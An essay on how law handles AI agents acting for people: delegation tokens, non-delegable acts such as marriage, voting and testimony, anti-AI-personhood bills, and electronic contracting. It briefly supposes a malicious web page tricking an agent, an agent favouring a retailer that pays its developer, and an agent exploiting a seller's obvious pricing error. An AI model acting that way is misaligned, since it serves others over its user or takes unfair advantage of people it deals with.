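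The limits are hard to write because ordinary phrases such as "private emails" mean different things to different people, and would fail the two-clerks test suggested above for presidential instructions. South and colleagues propose letting users write instructions in ordinary language, which a language model would turn into exact rules for the user to approve. For example, a user might let the agent edit one project's files but bar it from the financial folders. Conventional software would enforce the rule, so the agent could not open those folders even if a malicious web page tricked it into trying.

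According to the same paper, users may miss errors in the translation, and people who get too many permission requests start to approve them without reading. The paper leaves testing these translations to future work, so it offers a design but no evidence yet that ordinary users could set limits correctly.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or "whether that authority was validly granted". The paper's proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Machine-readable legal instruments would govern each agent, and software would evaluate those instruments as the agent acted, taking account of the legislation and court decisions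 then in force. The proposal is aimed mainly at large organisations whose agents deal with one another. Its open questions include empirical validation and a formal analysis of possible attacks.

Both designs would serve the evidentiary function better than most paper powers do. A delegation token can record the exact scope and date of the authority, and a log can show each use of it. A widely accepted format would also serve the channelling function, since an airline that could verify authority in a second would have less reason to refuse it than a bank clerk has to refuse an unfamiliar photocopy. Revocation could improve the most, because the son's copy would be useless if the bank had to check a live register on Tuesday. But the checks need to happen every time, and South and colleagues warn that shortcuts that skip the full login procedure weaken them.

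It is less clear that delegating to an AI agent serves the cautionary function. A principal who initials a warning about gifts at least sees the word "gift", whereas someone setting up an agent may click through a login, a registration and a delegation in under a minute to get to the task they want done.

No step in the token procedure does the certificate provider's job. If the son knows his mother's password, he can create a delegation token in her name, and every signature on it will verify. The signatures will also verify if he sits beside her and tells her what to press. A login shows that someone controls an account, and a stronger identity check would show that she was present, but neither shows that she understood the authority or gave it freely. Registering the agent under her name, as Blycha and colleagues propose, would identify her as the responsible person, but someone would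 still have to talk to her to settle the question they raise of whether she validly granted the authority.

This omission is reasonable for most tasks, such as booking a flight. England requires an independent certificate for lasting powers because the principal may later be unable to supervise the attorney, whereas a healthy user can read the airline's confirmation and complain if it is wrong. Such checking becomes less realistic when agents make hundreds of transactions a week, because even a user with full mental capacity lacks the time. If a user loses capacity through dementia, a token with no early expiry date could keep working long after an ordinary power of attorney would have ended, because nothing in the token shows that loss.

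The designs also leave out the attorney's personal responsibility. Under the model statute, a human attorney must act in good faith and, unless the document provides otherwise, loyally and with ordinary care. A court can order an attorney who breaks these duties to repay the money, but it cannot collect from software. A son who used an AI agent to manage his mother's accounts would probably be liable for its mistakes. The statute protects attorneys who carefully choose and monitor "another person" to help them, but that protection would not cover the use of a program.

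Section 201 would be easier to copy. A delegation token could exclude gifts, beneficiary changes and further delegation unless the user approved each one, much as payment mandates can cap what an agent spends. Further delegation needs particular care. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent states its understanding of the limits, and either the user or the project-management agent approves them. If the project-management agent approves them, the accounting agent receives authority without any human having chosen it. Under section 201, an attorney could delegate this way only if the principal had expressly allowed it.

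## Marriage, voting and oaths: acts tied to the person

A power of attorney cannot cover some acts, however broadly the principal words it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law that American courts often follow, people can ordinarily empower others to act for them. Section 3.04 makes an exception for non-delegable acts, which do not count as the principal's when an agent performs them. If a man sends his brother to vote in his place, the brother's ballot does not count as the man's vote, even if the brother marks the name the man chose.

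The standard examples of acts that a person cannot delegate are voting in a public election, testifying under oath, making a will and, in most places, marrying. Section 3.04 sets out what happens when an act is non-delegable but gives no test for recognising one. An Arkansas appeals court wrote in 2003 that an act may require personal performance because of a contract, public policy or the nature of the act. Contract is the easiest reason to apply. Someone who commissions a portrait from a particular painter need not accept one by the painter's assistant. An older treatise, excerpted in Chest of Books' *Sec. 10. Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, gives official duties as an example of public policy, since somebody chose the official to perform them. The third reason, the nature of the act, explains little because it only restates that the act is personal.

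### Decisions that nobody can make for another adult

In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* usually lets somebody else decide for an adult who lacks capacity, if the decision is in that adult's best interests. For example, a son with the right power of attorney can sell his mother's house, and a judge can approve an operation. But under section 27, nothing in the Act permits anyone to consent on another person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or the adoption of a child, or to give the consents that fertility law requires. The Act also doesn't let anyone make a parent's decisions about a child for them, except about the child's property. Under section 29, nobody can use the Act to vote on another person's behalf in a referendum or an election for public office.

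These exclusions apply to judges as well as relatives. The Court of Protection can declare whether someone has the capacity to marry, but Michelmores' *When does someone have capacity to marry* explains that it cannot decide whether marriage, or a particular spouse, would be good for them. A woman must therefore understand what marriage is to marry even a devoted partner of twenty years, and if she does, she may marry a man her whole family distrusts.

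Yet the same court can order a will for someone who lacks capacity. This is probably because property has to go to somebody when its owner dies, whereas nobody has to be married and an election can go ahead without any one person's vote. If there is no will, general rules of inheritance decide who gets the property, and a judge may be able to do better for a particular family.

Best interests would also be a poor guide to voting. Suppose a man with advanced dementia voted Labour for fifty years. His wife could predict his vote with some confidence, but she cannot cast it for him. A judge voting in his best interests would have to decide which party would serve him best, and the state would be casting its citizens' votes. The man may still vote if he is able to, because in 2006 Parliament abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could bar them from voting.

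Marriage carries a greater risk of exploitation. Irwin Mitchell's *A Local Authority v AC* explains that arranging a marriage for someone who lacks the capacity to consent can be a crime even without threats or pressure. In the 2026 case it describes, the Court of Protection had to consider whether a person known as AC had the capacity to marry, while criminal proceedings over AC's marriage were under way. The offence can cover a mother who sincerely wants her disabled son to have a wife to look after him when she is gone, as well as someone who arranges a marriage out of greed. A court would find it hard to tell them apart, since both would say that the marriage was for the person's own good.

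The exclusion does not protect people who have just enough capacity to marry. In England, marriage automatically cancels an earlier will unless the person made the will with that marriage in mind. Making a will requires more understanding than marrying does, so a person could marry someone who is after their money, lose their old will and be unable to make a new one. The Law Commission recommended abolishing automatic cancellation in 2025.

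### Marrying by proxy

Montana requires the consent of both parties to a marriage, but it lets a couple marry even if neither is at the wedding (Montana Legislature, *40-1-103. Formalities*, 2025). A party who cannot attend may authorise a third person, in writing, to act as proxy. The officiant must be convinced that the absent party cannot attend and "has consented to the marriage". If the officiant has doubts, the couple can ask a court for permission. Both parties can use this procedure at once, in which case two proxies exchange the vows.

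Double-proxy marriage in Montana grew mainly because of soldiers. Flathead Beacon's *Double Proxy Weddings Boom in the Flathead* (2012) traces the local boom to 2003, when the father of a soldier in Iraq asked Dean Knapton whether his son could marry his Italian girlfriend this way, and Knapton looked into the law. Montana Legislature's *HB0361* restricted proxy marriage in 2007 to couples in which at least one person is a Montana resident or on active duty in the US armed forces. The procedure is still in the state's code, according to Counsel Stack's *Montana § 40-1-301 (Solemnization And Registration)* (2026). *It's Only Legal in Four States and Montana Is One of Them*, from the local radio station 560 KMON, repeats an unattributed estimate of more than 4,000 double-proxy marriages in one year. It names California, Colorado and Texas as the other states that allow proxy weddings, though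 those states require at least one of the couple to be present.

The Catholic Church also permits marriage by proxy, but its Code of Canon Law lets the proxy decide very little. The absent person must personally appoint the proxy and give them a special mandate to marry one named individual. The proxy cannot pass the job to anyone else. The absent person signs the mandate, normally along with a priest or two witnesses. If the absent person changes their mind or loses the use of reason before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if the proxy and the other spouse knew nothing about it.

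Ordinary agency law would protect the other party in that situation, as it protects a bank that relies in good faith on a revoked power of attorney. Under the Restatement, a principal's change of mind ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Canon law offers no such protection because a marriage requires more than the proxy's authority. It also requires the spouse's own consent, which must still exist at the moment of the vows.

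English judges took a similar view in *Apt v Apt* (1947). A woman in London had signed a document authorising someone in Buenos Aires to stand in for her at her wedding to a man living in Argentina. She later argued that the marriage was void. The Court of Appeal upheld it because Argentine law allowed proxies, and the court treated the use of a proxy as part of the form of the ceremony, which is governed by the law of the place where the wedding happens. The woman had chosen her husband herself, and the proxy had only expressed her choice at the ceremony.

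American immigration law is stricter. A ceremony at which the couple were not physically together does not make them spouses under that law unless they have since consummated the marriage. Congress evidently worried that people would marry only on paper to get visas.

An AI agent could find a soldier a partner, fill in the licence application and book the stand-ins. Even if he told it to, it could not marry him to whomever it judged most suitable, because he would not have consented to marry that person. The agent also could not easily be a stand-in, because Montana requires a stand-in to be a "person".

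### Voting through someone else

Great Britain allows some voters to use a proxy. A voter who cannot reasonably be expected to get to the polling station, because of illness, work or a holiday, for example, may appoint another eligible voter to vote for them. Since October 2023, one person can be a proxy for at most four others, at most two of whom can be civilians living in the country. The voter is supposed to tell the proxy whom to vote for, but cannot check that the proxy did as asked, because the ballot is secret. A relative with a power of attorney cannot appoint a proxy for someone who lacks capacity, because that would get round section 29.

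American states do not allow proxy voting in public elections. Voters who cannot attend can usually get an absentee ballot, which they mark themselves and return by post. Secrecy is one reason to prefer absentee ballots to proxies. A voter has to tell a proxy which candidate to choose, and an employee whose proxy is the boss may not feel free to name their real choice. Marking a ballot at home isn't fully private either, but a voter who is alone need not tell anyone.

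Vote-selling is a stronger argument against proxies. Someone who buys votes at a polling station cannot see what the sellers do in the booth, so the sellers can take the money and vote as they like. A buyer who acts as the sellers' proxy marks the ballots personally and knows the votes were cast as agreed. Proxies also threaten equality between voters, because a landlord or party organiser could collect the votes of everyone who depended on them. The British cap prevents most of this collecting, but a buyer who needs only a few votes in a close local election could have several friends act as proxies.

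These objections are all weaker when applied to company votes. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a shareholder can let a proxy vote their shares, and can sometimes make the arrangement irrevocable. Voting rights normally come with the shares, which people buy and sell openly, so nobody expects shareholders to have equal influence.

Legislatures are an intermediate case. From May 2020 to January 2023, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through a colleague. A colleague could act for up to ten members and had to follow exact instructions from each. Members' votes are public, so an absent member could see at once whether the colleague had obeyed. This makes a dishonest proxy much less dangerous than in a secret ballot. Opponents still thought members had a duty to turn up, and a new Republican majority ended the practice.

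### Swearing to what one knows

Testimony is harder to delegate than marriage because even an honest messenger cannot be cross-examined in the witness's place. Suppose a pedestrian saw a van run a red light and hit a cyclist. She could send her assistant to court with a careful account of it. The van driver's lawyer would ask how far away she was standing, whether the sun was in her eyes and whether she knew the cyclist. The assistant could only repeat what she had said, and could not answer any question she had not thought of.

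American federal courts therefore require ordinary witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe. Witnesses must also swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, in a form meant to impress that duty on their conscience. Perjury is the crime of deliberately lying under oath about something that matters to the case. If the pedestrian had invented the red light, her assistant could repeat the story under oath in good faith without committing a crime, and she would have sworn to nothing. Delegation would thus separate the person who knows what happened from the person a court can punish for lying. The mortgage companies' affidavits failed in a related way because Jeffrey Stephan swore to facts he had not checked.

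The knowledge requirement has exceptions. Expert witnesses can give opinions about events they did not see. When an opponent wants to question a company before trial, the company must choose people to speak for it and prepare them with the information it can reasonably find. These people may have learned most of that information while preparing, but they are human beings under oath, and the opponent can question them about the source of each answer. Computer-generated records can also be evidence, commonly with a signed certificate from someone qualified to explain how the system works. An AI agent's log could be used to show that the agent sent an order at 9:14, but a person would have to vouch for the log.

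Many oaths are promises rather than evidence. New citizens who swear allegiance to the United States make a promise about their own future conduct, and nobody else can make it for them. In 2000 Congress allowed immigration officials to waive the oath for people whose disabilities prevent them from understanding it. A guardian can complete the application on such a person's behalf, but does not swear allegiance in their place.

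### The avatar in a New York courtroom

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old man, was representing himself in an employment dispute before a New York appeals court. The judges had agreed to his request to play a recorded video of his argument. The video opened with a young man speaking, and after about a sentence Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was counsel for the case. Dewald said he had generated him with AI.

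The judge had the video turned off and told Dewald, "I don't appreciate being misled" (Neumeister, 2025, *A man who used an AI avatar in court*). She then let him argue the appeal himself. Dewald later apologised, writing that he had "inadvertently misled" the court (eWeek, *Man Chastised By Angry Judge for Using AI Avatar in Appeals Case*). He had thought the avatar would speak without his usual mumbling, and had first tried to make one that looked like him but ran out of time. In December 2025, New York's highest court refused him permission to appeal further, without giving reasons (New York Court of Appeals, *Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co*, 2025).

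The avatar was presenting legal argument, not testimony. The court objected because Dewald had not told it beforehand that he would use an avatar. It cannot have objected simply to him using somebody else's voice, since he could have hired a lawyer to make the whole argument for him. A litigant who disclosed the avatar in advance, and explained that a speech difficulty made it necessary, would have a much better case for using one. But judges ask questions during an appeal, and a recording cannot answer them. If a live AI agent answered instead, it would be doing a lawyer's work without a licence, and the judges could not discipline it for misleading them.

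### Carrying a choice and making one

The usual explanation for requiring people to do these acts themselves is that the acts express the will of the person who does them. If an assistant pays a gas bill, the company gets its money, and it doesn't matter who sent it. But if a bride learns that the groom's assistant accepted her proposal without asking him, she will conclude that he never agreed to marry her. On this view, a vow or vote made by a delegate is a different act, however well the delegate performs it.

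But people often need help to express themselves, and their acts still count when they get it. A deaf groom can take his vows through an interpreter. American courts also let witnesses testify through interpreters, who must swear to translate truthfully. Under the federal Voting Rights Act, a voter who needs help because of blindness, disability or inability to read or write can choose almost anyone to give it. The main exceptions are the voter's employer and union, which might pressure the voter. Federal law also requires polling places to have equipment that lets disabled voters vote privately. The vote is still the voter's own even if the machine reads the choices aloud and marks the paper.

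This reply refutes the idea that a person's own hand or voice must carry out the act. It also shows that the expressive argument cannot explain the American ban on proxy voting, since a brother who marks the ballot exactly as instructed is expressing the voter's choice. The ban has to rest on secrecy, vote-selling and equality. The reply does not justify a delegate who makes the choice, such as the wife who is sure that her husband would have voted Labour again. An AI agent that had read twenty years of someone's messages might predict their vote more accurately than a spouse could, but it would still be a prediction, and the voter might have changed their mind on the way to the polls.

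Helpers can cross this line without noticing. In facilitated communication, which became popular around 1990, a helper supported the hand or arm of a disabled person, often someone with autism who did not speak, while that person typed. Many families believed they were hearing from their children for the first time. Researchers then showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers named what the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages themselves, though most believed they were not.

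Software that turns a few taps into fluent sentences could cause the same confusion. A man who has lost his speech may use it to make his own vows, or it may generate vows that he merely fails to reject. An officiant could check by asking him a question whose answer the software could not predict, or by having the software suggest a wrong answer to see whether he corrects it.

### Laws against AI spouses and AI persons

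American legislators have paid more attention to the possibility that an AI system might itself marry. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, describes users of companion apps who exchange symbolic vows with chatbots, and a website that sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15. American law does not recognise these unions as marriages. Parham counts 23 state bills since 2022 that target the rights an AI system could hold.

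| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies personhood to AI along with other nonhuman things | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Denies AI personhood and makes any attempted marriage to it void | In a House committee; unlikely to pass in 2026 |
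| Missouri | Similar to Ohio's | Passed the Senate in 2026; a House committee rejected it in May |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood and the rights of a spouse | Passed the House in March 2026; stalled in the Senate |

Tennessee's law passed the House by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the law's sponsors spoke of protecting human dignity and cited attempts to run chatbots for public office.

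Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2 but then "got caught up in the Senate", according to its sponsor, quoted in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In Missouri, state senator Joe Nicola plans to file a similar bill for the session that starts in January. Ohio's bill will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year, and Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation by then.

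The Ohio bill is mostly about responsibility for harm. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not own property, run a company or bear liability, and the owner or user who directed it would be responsible for the harm it caused. The bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. It does not need that declaration to achieve any of this, since a company can be liable without being conscious and the law does not let anyone marry one.

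The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that such laws permanently settle an open scientific question, with no expiry date and no requirement to review the evidence. A legislature can still repeal such a law, so "permanently" is too strong, but repeal takes more effort than letting a law expire. The article also notes that the Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court.

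These measures would do little to settle what an AI agent may do for a human. Excluding software from the meaning of "person" would generally keep it out of any role that a statute reserves for a person, such as standing proxy at a wedding. But the Ohio bill would not stop a bride from having an agent apply for her licence or write her vows. Shawn Bayern, a law professor whom Parham interviewed, suggests considering one legal right at a time and asking whom it would help or hurt. That seems better than a general declaration about what AI is, because the reasons for not letting software consent to a marriage have little to do with whether it should be able to open a bank account.

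## Contracts and payments made by software

Commercial contracts require far less human involvement than marriage or voting. A company can owe money under a contract that none of its staff knew about. American legislators established this rule around 2000, when the software involved mostly reordered stock, and the same statutes now apply to AI agents that choose what to buy.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

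The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model law that every American state except New York has adopted. Section 14, which the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A person can also make a contract with a program by doing something they are free to refuse and should know will complete the deal, such as clicking a purchase button.

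UETA defines an electronic agent as any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Despite the word "agent", UETA's drafters thought of the program as its user's tool. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the definition is probably broad enough to cover today's AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise concludes that purchases an AI agent makes for a consumer can be valid.

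Contracts normally require each side to intend to make a deal, but a program has no intentions that the law recognises. The drafters answered that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. Suppose a car maker's computer orders brake pads whenever stock falls below 500, and the supplier's computer accepts. The car maker decided in advance what to order and when, so its intention is easy to find in the program.

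This is harder when a workshop owner tells an AI agent to "keep us stocked". The developer programmed the agent but the owner uses it, and Proskauer points out that they may want different things. For example, a developer could make its agent favour a retailer that pays for referrals. The owner would probably still have to pay the retailer, and could then try to recover the loss from the developer, but the developer's terms of service are likely to disclaim responsibility.

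Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) has a similar rule. A contract does not fail solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that what they did is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not explain when this condition is met, but UETA attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, which the drafters took to include the acts of the person's programs. States that adopt the official text of UETA can generally apply it in place of E-SIGN's main rules.

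Both statutes remove only one objection to a contract. A court can still find that the parties never agreed on a quantity or that one of them lied, and UETA applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically. The two acts also let an electronic record and signature satisfy most laws that require a signed writing, so a program can produce the one that American law requires for sales of $500 or more. The record still serves as evidence, probably better than paper does, but it no longer reliably cautions anyone, because there may be no person present when the program signs.

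### Correcting errors

UETA protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a builder wants 10 bags of cement and types 100 on a supplier's website. If the site gave the builder no chance to prevent or correct the error, section 10 lets the builder cancel. The builder must tell the supplier promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the cement, and not have used or benefited from it. The supplier cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

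The supplier can avoid the problem by adding a page that shows the order for the builder to confirm. UETA doesn't require this page, but it gives the supplier a good reason to provide one. The page also restores some of the cautionary function, because seeing 100 bags and the total price makes the builder check the order again.

Section 10 gives much less protection to people whose own agent makes the mistake. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and whose agent orders 101 two-packs. The user made no typing error, so the builder's right to cancel does not apply. The user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. An order for 101 two-packs to a small flat might give the seller that reason. But if a user set a $100 limit for running shoes and the agent spent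 $300, the shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The parties can do better by agreeing on a way to detect errors. For example, a café and its supplier might agree that the supplier's system will query any order more than five times the usual size. If it skips the query and an order arrives with an extra zero, the café can avoid the order, as long as it followed its own side of the procedure and the query would have revealed the error. An AI agent could easily follow such a procedure, but most consumers have no such agreement with the shops they use.

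The law protects people more from their own typing errors than from their agents' misreadings. This is reasonable as long as users can make their agents ask before buying. Proskauer expects this safeguard to weaken as people get used to their agents and approve purchases without checking them.

### What E-SIGN left out

Section 103 of E-SIGN, also in the U.S. Code, lists nine areas in which the act does not override other laws that may require paper. They are:

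- wills and trusts created by wills;
- adoption, divorce and other family matters;
- most of the Uniform Commercial Code apart from sales and leases of goods;
- court orders, notices and official court documents;
- notices that a utility is cutting off water, heat or power;
- notices of default, foreclosure, eviction and similar action involving someone's main home;
- notices cancelling health insurance or life insurance benefits;
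- recalls of products that endanger health or safety;
- papers that must travel with hazardous materials.

An exclusion leaves other law to decide whether electronic documents are allowed, which is why a state can pass an electronic wills act.

The nine exceptions exist for different reasons. UETA's drafters left out the commercial code's rules on cheques and electronic fund transfers because those systems involve many parties besides the two making the deal. A driver carrying dangerous chemicals needs papers that firefighters can find at the scene of a crash. Most of the other exceptions concern a person's family, home, health or basic services. Several cover notices that can seriously harm people who miss them. A person who has forgotten a gas bill may not know to look for a notice, unlike a buyer who has ordered cement and is waiting for a reply.

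Congress asked for a review of the exclusions after three years. *Electronic Signatures* (2003), by NTIA, the federal agency that advises on communications policy, recommended keeping all nine with some changes. One change would have let utilities send shut-off notices electronically to customers who had signed up for electronic billing. The agency relied partly on consumers' lack of confidence in computers, which is weak evidence about people who now bank on their phones. The exclusion for utility notices is still in the code, without the proposed change.

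AI agents are a newer reason for caution about sending shut-off warnings by email. An agent that sorts a user's email might file the warning with the ordinary bills, leaving the user unaware of it until the power is cut. An agent might also notice the warning and pay the bill within a minute, when the user would have left a letter unopened. Utilities could send the notice by both email and post.

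### A name at the foot of an email

Under section 2 of the same 1989 Act that governs deeds, a contract to sell land in England must be in writing, contain all the agreed terms, and be signed by or for each party. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), Judge Pearce, in the County Court at Manchester, had to decide whether an email footer could be a signature for this purpose. His was apparently the first reported ruling on the point.

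The case began as a dispute over a right of way near Lake Windermere. As Browne Jacobson's *Neocleous and another v Rees [2019] EWHC 2462 (Ch)* (2019) explains, the two sides' solicitors settled it in a chain of emails. Christine Rees would transfer a small piece of land to her neighbours, the Neocleouses, for £175,000. Rees's solicitor ended his email with "Many thanks", and Microsoft Outlook added his name, job and contact details underneath. Rees argued that signing meant writing one's name personally, even if on a screen.

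The judge disagreed and found "a clear intention" to authenticate or sign the agreement, according to Legal Futures' *E-mail footer counted as signature for property contract*. Somebody had set up Outlook to add the footer, so it was not purely automatic, and the solicitor knew it would appear. His writing "Many thanks" suggested he was relying on the footer to supply his name. The recipient also could not tell whether he had typed the footer himself.

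The solicitor in *Neocleous* still wrote and sent the email. As with the presidential autopen, a person made the decision and a machine supplied the signature. If an AI agent had negotiated the price and sent the email overnight with the same footer, the only human intention would have been in setting up the agent. An English court might accept that as enough, but *Neocleous* does not establish this and, as a county court decision, does not bind other courts.

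Landowners who want an AI agent to negotiate without committing them could put "subject to contract" in the title of its emails. Simmons & Simmons' *Automatically generated email signature creates a valid contract* suggests this precaution for human correspondence. English courts normally take these words to mean that nobody intends to be bound yet. The owner should set the email system to add them automatically, because an agent could leave them out.

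### Signatures and seals in Europe

An email footer can show both where the email came from and that somebody agreed to its contents. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 uses electronic seals for the first purpose and electronic signatures for the second. An organisation with legal personality, such as a company, can create a seal, but only a natural person (a human being) can create a signature.

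The regulation sets several levels of security. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer, be uniquely linked to them, and reveal any later change to the document. The signer must also be able to use the signing key under their "sole control" with a high level of confidence. A "qualified" signature also requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

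An advanced seal has similar requirements, but the organisation needs only "control" of the key, since several employees or a server may use it. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the organisation and that nobody has altered it. An electricity company could seal a million bills overnight, and customers could check that their bills were genuine, but nobody would think a director had read them. By contrast, a director who puts a qualified signature on a loan agreement has personally agreed to the loan.

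An AI agent's act is more like a seal than a signature. If a warehouse company's agent orders forklifts, the supplier needs to know that the order came from the company's system and that nobody has changed it. A seal can prove both. A director's signature on the order would falsely suggest that the director had approved it. It also might not qualify as an advanced signature, because a director whose agent can sign at any hour hardly has sole control of the key. Some services keep people's signing keys on remote servers, but they are supposed to ensure that only the signer can trigger a signature.

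A seal doesn't prove that the company authorised the agent to buy forklifts, so the supplier still needs a rule of attribution. The analogy also leaves out consumers, because private individuals cannot create seals under the regulation. Someone whose agent books a hotel can sign to show personal agreement, but has no equivalent way to mark a message as sent by their software. The delegation tokens described under powers of attorney could fill that gap in practice, though the regulation doesn't give them the status of a seal.

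### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In April 2017 two customers of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, unknowingly paid about 250 times the going rate. Quoine normally supplied its market with orders through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. After a password change, an oversight at Quoine cut the program off from those prices, and most of the orders disappeared. Quoine's software then calculated that the two customers, who had borrowed to trade, no longer had enough security for their loans, and it automatically bought the currency they owed at the best price on offer.

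The only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set its software to quote a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when there were too few orders to calculate a sensible price. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 then sued.

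Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake. A contract is generally void for unilateral mistake only if the other side knew about the mistake. No human at B2C2 was watching the trades, so the majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) looked at what Boonen, the programmer, knew. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such a program generally does only what its programmer set it to do, so the programmer's knowledge stands in for the trader's.

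WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of this. The court considers the period from the programming until the contract is formed. If Boonen had seen the market failing that night and left the program running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost.

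The court found no such knowledge. It also held that the customers had not been mistaken about the contracts' terms. According to Asia Law Network, their mistaken assumption was about how the platform worked, and Quoine was responsible for setting limits that would block such trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should not let B2C2 keep the profit just because computers had made the trades.

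The majority's approach works for a program like Boonen's, since he chose the fallback price himself. It is much less suitable for an AI agent that can respond differently to the same request. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that run without human involvement. Suppose a dealer tells an agent to buy used vans cheaply. The agent finds one listed at £1,200, writes in its working notes that the seller has probably left off a zero, and buys it. Neither the dealer nor the developer knew about the van. If a court looked only for human knowledge, the dealer would keep a bargain that a human buyer with the same suspicion would probably have lost.

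### Tool, agent or something between

One way to deal with the van is to treat the AI agent as a legal agent, because the law usually treats a principal as knowing what an agent learns on the job. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement of agency law, advises against this. Her forthcoming article, as reviewed in Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it. The agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses, but software can't owe loyalty or be liable. Making software more capable does not change this, because legal personality comes from legislation.

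Other scholars borrow from agency law without claiming that software is a legal person. Noam Kolt's article "Governing AI Agents" (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. An agent may have information its principal lacks, use its discretion badly, serve somebody else's interests, or pass the work to another agent. Kolt also warns that familiar remedies, such as offering an employee a bonus or checking a sample of their work, may fail with AI agents, because bonuses do not motivate software and it may act too fast to supervise.

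DeMott and Kolt are closer than the labels suggest, since DeMott also accepts that parts of agency law could be useful. One part is apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent may act for the principal. Mik doubts that this fits software, because someone who uses a shopping bot on a retailer's site probably thinks they are dealing with the retailer, not a representative. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, treating the bot as part of the airline's website. Mik argues that if the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway, so apparent authority adds nothing.

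Whether the law treats software as a tool or like a human employee could matter to users, because a tool has no limits of authority. Suppose a buyer's software agent shows a shop a delegation token with a $100 limit and then agrees to pay $300 for running shoes. If the law treated the software like an employee, the shop could not easily claim it believed the software had authority to spend $300. If the software is only a tool, the buyer made the offer and needs some other defence. Applying the rule about limits of authority to software seems sensible, and does not require deciding whether software is a person.

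DeMott also discusses treating users as knowing what their AI agents know, which could simplify lawsuits. Mik is cautious because it is hard to find out what a language model "knows" from its training, and unfair to assume its user knows it too. A narrower rule would count only what the agent found or wrote down while doing the task. The van dealer would then be treated as knowing about the note on the missing zero, but not every fact about van prices in the model's training data.

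The United Nations' trade law commission also regards automated systems as tools. The guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, explains that such systems have no independent will or legal personality, and it avoids saying that they make "decisions" (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers AI systems whose output is unpredictable as well as simpler programs. It has no force until a country enacts it.

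Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. Otherwise, an act is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. If it is unclear who that person is, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that merely supplies the system to others is not necessarily its user.

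Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits the rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated act if the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that that person did not expect it. Suppose a café has bought 40 boxes of napkins every month for years, and its agent orders 4,000. Its regular supplier should realise that something is wrong and could not hold the café to the order. A new supplier might reasonably think the order came from a large chain, in which case the café would have to pay or find another defence.

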